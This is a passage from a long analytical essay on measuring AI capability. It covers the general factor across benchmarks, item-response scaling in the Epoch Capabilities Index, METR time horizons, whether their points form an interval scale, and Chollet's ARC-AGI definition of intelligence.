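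These explanations predict similar correlations but different results from training. If there is a single ability, a developer who raises it will improve performance on every test. In Thomson's model, improving one skill raises scores on about half the tests but leaves the other 999 skills unchanged. Under mutualism, improving one ability improves only the others that it helps to build, directly or indirectly.

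AI models' scores could also rise together, producing a positive manifold, for other reasons. Krakauer points out that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, that developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, and that companies optimise for known benchmarks.

### What analysts have found in AI benchmarks

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across more than a dozen benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as its rank on one in the same category.

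David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied the results of 591 models on 12 tests in 2024. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters in a model. Krakauer attributes around 66% of the variance to this factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it general achievement instead of intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence of reasoning that does not depend on such knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a general factor, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

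Other teams have found more factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2026, Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu observes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. Maimon and colleagues used a threshold for the total variance explained along with Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1. In a small sample, even random data produce eigenvalues that high, so Kaiser's rule can keep too many factors. The estimates from Burnell's team are also uncertain because it had barely more models than tasks.

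A second factor can reflect who built the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, Epoch AI's single capability score. The first component explains about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath. The analyst named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

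Epoch AI attributes the component to Anthropic's focus on coding and other tasks in which a model uses tools. It takes the result as weak evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately. The component is of borderline significance, and the analyst filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, so the finding is best treated as tentative.

### Whether the general factor is just model size

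A model with more parameters usually does better on most tests, so the general factor may be an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. He used their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each score from the number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the positive manifold, but not most of it.

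Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion created by size, but his comparison of factor models does not support this. In a standard factor model of his data, the largest of five factors held 72% of the shared variance. His own model allows size to influence each ability directly and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, and its two largest factors held 41% and 36%. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation but no adjustment for size, and its two largest factors held 41% and 37%. The S-shaped relation was therefore enough on its own to split the dominant factor.

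Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, given by over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, including a single general factor, six unrelated factors (one per benchmark), and a "bifactor" structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The bifactor structure predicted held-out answers better than the single factor did. The unrelated factors predicted them about as well as the bifactor structure, but reproduced the correlations between questions worst of all. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure. They describe the general factor as "real and stable", but consider it untenable to assume that it is the only factor.

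In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the general factor rose reliably with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors did not. The benchmarks were also poor guides to how abilities divide. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some of the remaining correlation must therefore be between questions from different benchmarks.

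The difference between a general factor and an average score matters most at the top of the leaderboard. Across all models, the official ranking and a ranking by the general factor correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the official top 10% are also in the top 10% by the general factor. But only one model in the official top 1% is also in the top 1% by the general factor. A developer that keeps the model with the best average may discard the one with the highest general factor.

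Large samples from open leaderboards also contain less information than their size implies. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are modified versions or combinations of a few base models. These near-copies have similar scores on every test. Hardy and colleagues' final statistical model allows for differences between contributors, which partly corrects for this.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

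Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes over time. He collected results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Four older benchmarks had enough results to compare across four periods. They cover academic knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

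| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest while all the companies relied on larger models and more text, which improved every ability together, and that it weakened as they began to specialise. The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. He sees signs of a second factor that separates the ability to search deeply for an answer from the ability to recall a wide range of facts.

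Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the last period has too little data to support a conclusion. Parallel analysis cannot run on four models and four tests. Even random scores for four models would typically put roughly 60% of the variance on the first component, so 64% is unremarkable. He also gives a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which is impossible. The eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4, and the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, leaving at most 1.44 for the second. The error seems to come from mixing two formulas for variance, and correcting it gives about 1.41.

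The fall between the two middle periods has better support. That comparison includes a fifth benchmark, the science test GPQA Diamond, and seven models in each period, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. General progress may explain part of this fall. Krakauer rejects that explanation on the grounds that each period covers only a few months, but the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so scores had less time to rise together in the later period. Saturation may also have contributed, since the average score rose from 59% to 80%.

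The general factor remained in all of these analyses. Among the 19 models from the whole span that had complete results on the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the trend in scores over time, it still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive.

He also looks for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark data. The ten remaining correlations have a mean of −0.24, and seven are negative. He concludes that improvement in one ability comes at the expense of another, but with five tests the mean would be about −1/4 even if no trade-offs existed. This is because subtracting a component with nearly equal weights makes each model's remaining scores add up to almost zero, so a model that is above zero on some tests has to be below zero on others. Only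 the differences between individual correlations and that mean are informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlate with each other (0.59), as do school arithmetic and programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of related abilities.

He also finds that the general factor "rotates" by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 enters the sample, which means that the weights of the five benchmarks change slightly. The old and new weights have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical, so they would rank models in almost the same order.

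### What one score fails to predict

Zhu tested the general factor on newer models and by a different standard. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low effort) had results on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measure an ability that the other eight do not. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and most of the rules before capturing the data, to guard against choosing favourable tests afterwards.

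Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, which is 79% of the variance. The second was 0.91, below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57. By the rule set in advance, there was one factor, and the work benchmarks did not form a second.

That factor is partly a trend over time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores on it. Zhu also fitted a model with three factors, more than the rule allowed, because the first factor's share of the shared variance is always 100% when there are no others. The share was 74.5%, and it fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below Zhu's threshold of 15, so Zhu reports the hypothesis as not met. The narrow miss matters little, because Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading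 of Kearns's results. The uncertainty matters more, as the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. In a second analysis with one entry for each of 89 base models, the drop was 24.1 points.

Newer models may score higher because they are more capable, so a link with release date does not make the factor an artefact. Removing the trend also removes that progress. The remaining differences are closer to what a buyer needs to know when choosing between models released at about the same time.

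Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either each model's average score or its scores on three factors. Both predictions used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For the four work benchmarks, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the information lost by averaging was not specific to paid work.

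The result reversed when Zhu used two methods based on decision trees, which predict a score by sorting models into groups. The average then gave better predictions for all four work benchmarks. Trees often need more than 96 examples to learn a smooth relation, and here they predicted less accurately than ridge regression whichever inputs they had. That is a reason to trust the ridge regression result more. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method, and Zhu chose ridge regression after having the data.

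Parallel analysis can find one factor even when several factors predict better. It requires a second factor to stand out clearly from chance, which is difficult with 96 configurations, but information too weak to pass that test can still improve a prediction. For someone comparing models, a single average captures most of the differences, and separate scores add a little more.

### From a population of models to a single model

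All these studies find a general factor in the differences between models. Correlations between test scores can only be calculated across several models, so the strength of the factor depends on which models an analyst includes.

Suppose five recent models take two tests and score (80, 70), (80, 90), (70, 80), (90, 80) and (80, 80). The correlation between the tests is zero, so a good result on one doesn't predict a good result on the other. Now add five old models that score 60 points lower on both tests: (20, 10), (20, 30), (10, 20), (30, 20) and (20, 20). Across all ten models, the correlation is 0.96 and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. Among the recent models alone, the correlation is still zero.

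Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this weakness. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more on a benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024.

A strong factor across models also doesn't show what will happen when a developer changes one model. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms and larger gardens, so a "general house factor" would summarise a housing market quite well, but adding a bathroom to a house doesn't enlarge its garden. Likewise, the most capable models may be good at both mathematics and writing because their developers spent more on both. Training one model on mathematics could improve its writing, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and the correlation across models is consistent with all three outcomes.

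Hardy and colleagues report a possible example of abilities moving in opposite directions. Among models of similar size, those trained to follow instructions in a chat format did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but tended to do worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the training may have impaired this kind of reasoning. But the comparison is between different models, and the estimate for MuSR was not very stable, so the result does not establish that the training was the cause.

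### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Some sceptics reject the comparison with human IQ altogether because machine abilities have appeared in an order that human development would not predict. Computers beat the best chess players decades before they could hold a conversation, and language models that passed professional exams still miscounted the letters in a word. No one could have predicted from a system's overall level which ability it would gain next or which simple task it would fail.

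This is a good argument against labels such as "dog-level" or "human-level" AI, which imply that machines will acquire abilities in a familiar order. It is a weaker argument against a general factor among machines. A general factor requires only that models that do better on one task do better on others on average, as they do in the benchmark data. It can exist even if machines acquire abilities in a strange order.

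A more technical objection is that tests may lack measurement invariance between people and machines. A test is invariant across two groups if members of either group with the same ability can expect the same score. If it isn't, a difference in scores between the groups may come from how the test works rather than from a difference in ability. For example, a mathematics test in English would underestimate students who know the mathematics but read little English. Tests designed for people may likewise depend on abilities that nearly all people have but some machines lack.

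Haznitrama and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they gave ten AI models adapted versions of three psychological tests. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. People solved about 81% of the picture version in an earlier study, but nine volunteers solved only 43% of a multiple-choice text version. The models tended to do better on text than on pictures. If both versions measured one ability in the same way in people and machines, the version that is harder for people should also be harder for the models.

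In another test, players search boxes for hidden tokens and have to avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven volunteers scored 0.90 on average without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so for people, much of the difficulty is remembering. All the models had a complete record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. In one picture condition, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it also received a text description, although the text added no information to the picture. A low score on this test may therefore indicate poor memory in a person but difficulty with images in a model.

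The human samples were small, and the picture and text versions of Raven's matrices used different puzzles, so these comparisons are not a formal test of invariance. They still weaken the case for scores that depend on a theory of human abilities. Kearns argues that researchers cannot carry over whole systems such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory without distorting them, because people, unlike AI models, do not see test questions in training data or get better at every task in proportion to their size. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues took from that theory may still be sensible goals for AI, but research on human tests does not show that they describe how AI abilities divide.

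Invariance can also fail between two AI models, for example if only one has seen the questions in training or can run code during the test. If their scores match, a single general factor fitted to both would give them the same ability estimate.

### How far the first premise holds

The first premise is approximately right as a claim about differences between current language models. Scores on different benchmarks correlate positively (the "positive manifold") in every large set of results described here, even after adjusting for model size or release date. A single number summarises most of the difference between weak and strong models, but it is less reliable for choosing among the best models, because specific strengths and the choice of analysis can change their order.

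The argument for optimisation needs a stronger claim, that one ability inside a system produces its scores and that training can raise it. Factor analysis of finished models cannot establish this, because Thomson's independent skills, mutualism and developers' simultaneous work on many tasks would all produce a similar pattern of scores. Optimisation could still work to some extent if the stronger claim were false. In Thomson's model, a developer who trained a system on every test in a broad set would improve many skills, but would have to improve them separately and would have no reason to expect progress on a skill that none of the tests used. To find out which situation they are in, developers would need to train a model on some tasks and measure whether it improves on others.

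## Putting models on one scale, and what its points mean

AI models have rarely all taken the same tests, which makes it harder to give each one a single number. GPT-2 and much weaker models would all score zero on FrontierMath, so the test would not separate them. Most recent models would get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Evaluators therefore have little reason to run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total.

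A plain average over such a patchy grid would favour models that had taken only easy tests. Ho and colleagues instead adapted item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty together, on one scale. Psychologists developed it to separate the two, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

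### From scores to a common scale

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's steepness. σ is the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model two units above that level should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. The calculation also works in reverse, so two models that score 88% and 27% on this benchmark are three units apart.

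The same reasoning can link models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. Both tests have a steepness of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not run | 0 |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not run | 73% | 4 |

On the easy test, the linking model comes out two units above the old one, and on the hard test, the new model comes out two units above the linking model. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, and the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. The equation also gives the missing scores, which are about 5% for the old model on the hard test and 98% for the new model on the easy test.

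In practice, the steepness has to be estimated too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it is useful over a narrower range. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

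*A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a trade-off for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive at one level of capability. Spreading the same number of questions across many levels covers a wider range, but each level has fewer questions, so the results are noisier.

Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses each benchmark's overall score because question-level results are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues point out that, with this approach, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

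### Building and anchoring the index

A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. It doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability. The current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability.

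The scores alone do not determine where the scale's zero lies or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C.

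A table that Epoch AI published in September 2026 includes these models, each of which had the highest score of its kind when it came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by convention |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
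| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*. Globaia, which charts the index, puts the record at 174 and credits it to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

A model's ECI can also change even though the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 150 in the September table to 152 on its own page. GPT-4 went from 126 to 122 in Globaia's chart, which widened the gap between it and GPT-5 from 24 points to 28. GPT-4's new score is still within its earlier uncertainty interval, but the change matters when comparing the rate of progress before and after GPT-5.

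### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues compared each benchmark's actual scores with those the equation gives. The equation accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The typical error across all the data was about ten percentage points. The program had used these same scores to estimate the capabilities, so these figures measure how well one number summarises known results and may overstate how well it would predict new ones.

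Some of the errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than their capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better on GeoBench than theirs implied. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

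### The time horizon

METR's time horizon puts models on a scale with familiar units. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. With logarithms to base 2, a model with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6 should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take a person about 24 minutes.

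This is the ECI equation with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty by timing people, whereas the ECI estimates it from AI models' scores. METR also runs the models it tests on a common set of tasks, so it has less need to link their results statistically.

The two measures agree closely when the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. When they repeated this with each of the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, a high figure can easily arise by chance.

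When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so by that conversion the time horizon has doubled about every four months. If a model with an ECI of 150 has a horizon of 2 hours, models at 155, 160 and 165 would have horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours. The straight line on an ECI graph and the exponential curve on a time-horizon graph therefore contain much the same information about the models.

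### Whether equal points mean equal progress

To show the true shape of AI progress, a graph needs an interval scale, on which a one-point gain means the same amount of progress at every level. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. It says that a gain from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score.

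In terms of the equation, this claim means that gaining ten ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score. From the steepness figures above, the factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

The objection is that the equal intervals come from the choice of curve. Under the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly five times as large an increase in capability as going from 50% to 60%. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, both take the same increase. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and they performed about equally well in cross-validation, which tests an equation on scores left out of the fit. The benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer one set of distances to the other.

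The choice between such curves makes only a modest difference to a graph covering several years. Many benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, so most models have some scores in the middle range, where the two curves are similar.

A more serious problem arises if the benchmarks' curves differ in shape. The index assumes that they are all logistic and differ only in position and steepness, so on any given benchmark, moving from 50% to 73% takes the same increase in capability as moving from 88% to 95%. There is no strong reason to expect this to hold for all of a coding test, a science exam and a set of visual puzzles.

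If each benchmark could have any rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. An analyst could replace every capability *C* with e^*C*, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, turning steady progress into accelerating progress, and no benchmark result could show which version was right.

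Even a perfect scale for benchmark performance might not be a scale for general ability. A strong chess program may never lose to a person, which makes its odds of winning infinite, but few people would call it infinitely better at chess. Similarly, a tenfold improvement in the odds of answering maths questions correctly need not be a tenfold improvement in mathematical ability.

### When the tests follow the models

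Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate current models, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. The tests therefore change along with the models, so an analyst may mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models' progress.

For example, suppose models improve over some period by 10 units in reasoning and 2 in everything else. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 6. If most new benchmarks test reasoning, so that it makes up 80% of the index, the same improvement raises the index by 8.4. Progress appears to have sped up by 40% because the meaning of "general capability" has shifted towards what the new models do best.

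Something like this may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% that April, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October as support. Reasoning models arrived in September, but many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared in the same period. In the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

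METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. A long task can separate models more sharply because many steps must go right. Two models with success rates of 90% and 95% per step would complete 35% and 60% of ten-step tasks. Scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

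If both measures have this distortion, their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems. A subset of mathematics benchmarks also shows a speed-up, but most of those benchmarks are recent and steep, and WeirdML shows no speed-up. Because the tests changed, the size of the acceleration is uncertain, and perhaps its existence too. A real acceleration is still possible, since reasoning models were a major technical advance.

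Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration also warrants caution. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just below their threshold of 2.

### Whether hours are a better unit

A time horizon of, say, two hours is appealing as a measure because it has a meaning outside the test and does not depend on which questions a designer included. By contrast, a gain of 20 percentage points on a 300-problem test such as FrontierMath means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that many similar problems require.

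Treating hours as units of ability leads to the strange conclusion that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. METR estimates the two models' time horizons at 293 and 719 minutes, so the gain of 426 minutes is larger than the earlier model's entire horizon.

The exponential growth may be partly due to measuring tasks by the time people need. A less able person usually takes several times as long as an expert, rather than a fixed number of minutes longer. On tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to set baseline times, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress through harder tasks will produce exponential growth in hours of human time.

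Hours might still be the right unit for economic value, since employers often pay for labour by the hour. But being able to complete an eight-hour test task is different from being able to do a day's work, and METR's tasks are cleaner and more self-contained than most jobs.

### The case for an approximately interval scale

The ECI can be useful for measuring distances even if it isn't a perfect interval scale. One argument for using it this way is that its scores have simple relations to quantities that weren't used to fit it. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier rose roughly in a straight line over time, and capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If the scale were badly warped at some point, these relations would probably bend there.

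The argument is limited because nobody knows whether true ability grows steadily with time or with the logarithm of compute. A scale on which ability grew exponentially would have equally simple relations to both. Early thermometers posed a similar problem. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands exactly evenly as temperature rises, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agreed at the fixed points could disagree in between. Physicists settled what equal steps in temperature were by refining their theories and instruments together, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of ability.

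A second argument is that the estimated rate of progress is stable. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, dropping randomly chosen benchmarks each time. The frontier's median yearly gain was 0.54 on their original scale, close to the 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The rate therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. This check would not detect a bias that most benchmarks share.

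The best argument is that any smooth rescaling is close to a straight line over short distances. If five ECI points double the time horizon, each one-point step is about 15% larger in hours than the step before it, so neighbouring steps are nearly equal in both units. On the same assumption, however, a one-point step at 160 is 64 times as large in hours as one at 130. The ECI is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two new models improved more on its predecessor, provided the gaps are larger than the uncertainty. It is much less reliable for comparing the pace of progress in 2023 with the pace in 2026.

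### Four scales instead of one

A single scale works worse when it includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. But because the equation gives each person or model only one capability number, a person who ranks above a model on one benchmark must rank above it on all of them.

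A summer 2026 version of the index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the weighted total goes into the logistic curve. The curve starts at the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a four-option exam. The test-takers include AI models and nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts.

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The builders had to add two assumptions. One is that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee at least as good as its members. The other is a mild expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the last. With both in place, all ten runs found the same four abilities:

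| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the newest models |

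The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale fitted to the same data. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from the models', so the result is weaker evidence against comparing AI models with each other by one number.

The human comparisons are also less well established than the four abilities. Four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The models' lead in science partly reflects how much they can recall. On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, although experts can do research that the test does not cover.

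The builders extrapolate from current trends and expect AI models to reach expert level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027. This forecast has the same problem with units, because each of the four scales still relies on the logistic curve. Some of the upward trend may also come from the four-ability version's advance assumption that newer models tend to be better. The ECI avoids this second problem because it ignores release dates.

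### What this means for forecasting and optimisation

Ho and colleagues extended their own trend to October 2028 and got a capability of 4.4 on their original scale, where GPT-5 has 2.65. This forecast can be tested, because the equation converts a predicted capability into predicted benchmark scores that people can later check. They found that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress because it could not account for the effect of reasoning models. The dispute about intervals instead affects whether a straight line on the index shows that ability itself is growing steadily, and whether a bend in the line shows that progress has accelerated.

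Optimisation depends much less on that step. Selecting among the finished models requires only their order, which stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change.

Distances between scores matter when a developer chooses between uncertain projects. Suppose one project will certainly add five ECI points, while another has an even chance of adding nine or none. The first has the higher expected gain in ECI, at 5 points against 4.5. But the second has the higher expected time horizon in hours, because it multiplies the horizon by about 2.2 on average, while the first doubles it. The better choice depends on the unit, even though finished models rank the same in both.

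The order of the models is also not fully reliable. In the September table, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of one another, and each had a 90% interval more than five points wide. Changing the mix of benchmarks can also reverse the order of two models. A developer who used the index to choose between versions would therefore need to keep the tests fixed during the comparison, and would need to add harder ones as the models approached full marks.

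The index might also rank models wrongly if developers had optimised for the benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported results with recent ones on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. The test was also indirect, because whether a company reported a score does not establish whether it trained for the benchmark.

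## Measuring how efficiently a system learns: the ARC-AGI tests

An ECI score or a time horizon measures what a model can do, but not how much preparation it needed. ARC Prize's point that developers can buy skill goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that a measure of intelligence has to take preparation into account. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it with abilities that also help them with other tasks, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

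Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He wanted a definition that developers could optimise, and suggested using a computable approximation of his formula as the objective. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data would not easily produce a high score. AI companies have since competed on these puzzles and their two successors, so the history of the series tests the third and fourth premises, that developers can raise a measured score and that the ability rises with it.

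### Chollet's definition

Three of the definition's four quantities measure information by program length, as universal intelligence does. Each compares that information with the length of the solution, which is the shortest program that does a task well enough.

- Scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that somebody assigns to it.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it trains on the task.
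- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, as a share of the solution.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training examples.

The formula combines them as follows:

*I* = Avg [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Avg is the average over all tasks in the scope, *ω* is the value of a task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it. *GD*, *P* and *E* are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. Σ is the sum over every course of training that ends in success, each weighted by its probability *p*, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

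Suppose the solution to a task is 100 bits long. In the simplest case, system A starts with 20 of those bits, gets 30 from training and has to work out the other 50 itself. Its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. System B starts with 70 bits, gets 20 from training and has to work out 10, so its fraction is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.11. Both systems end up equally good at the task, but A scores nine times as high. Giving a system more knowledge of the task in advance lowers its score because it raises the priors and leaves less to generalise.

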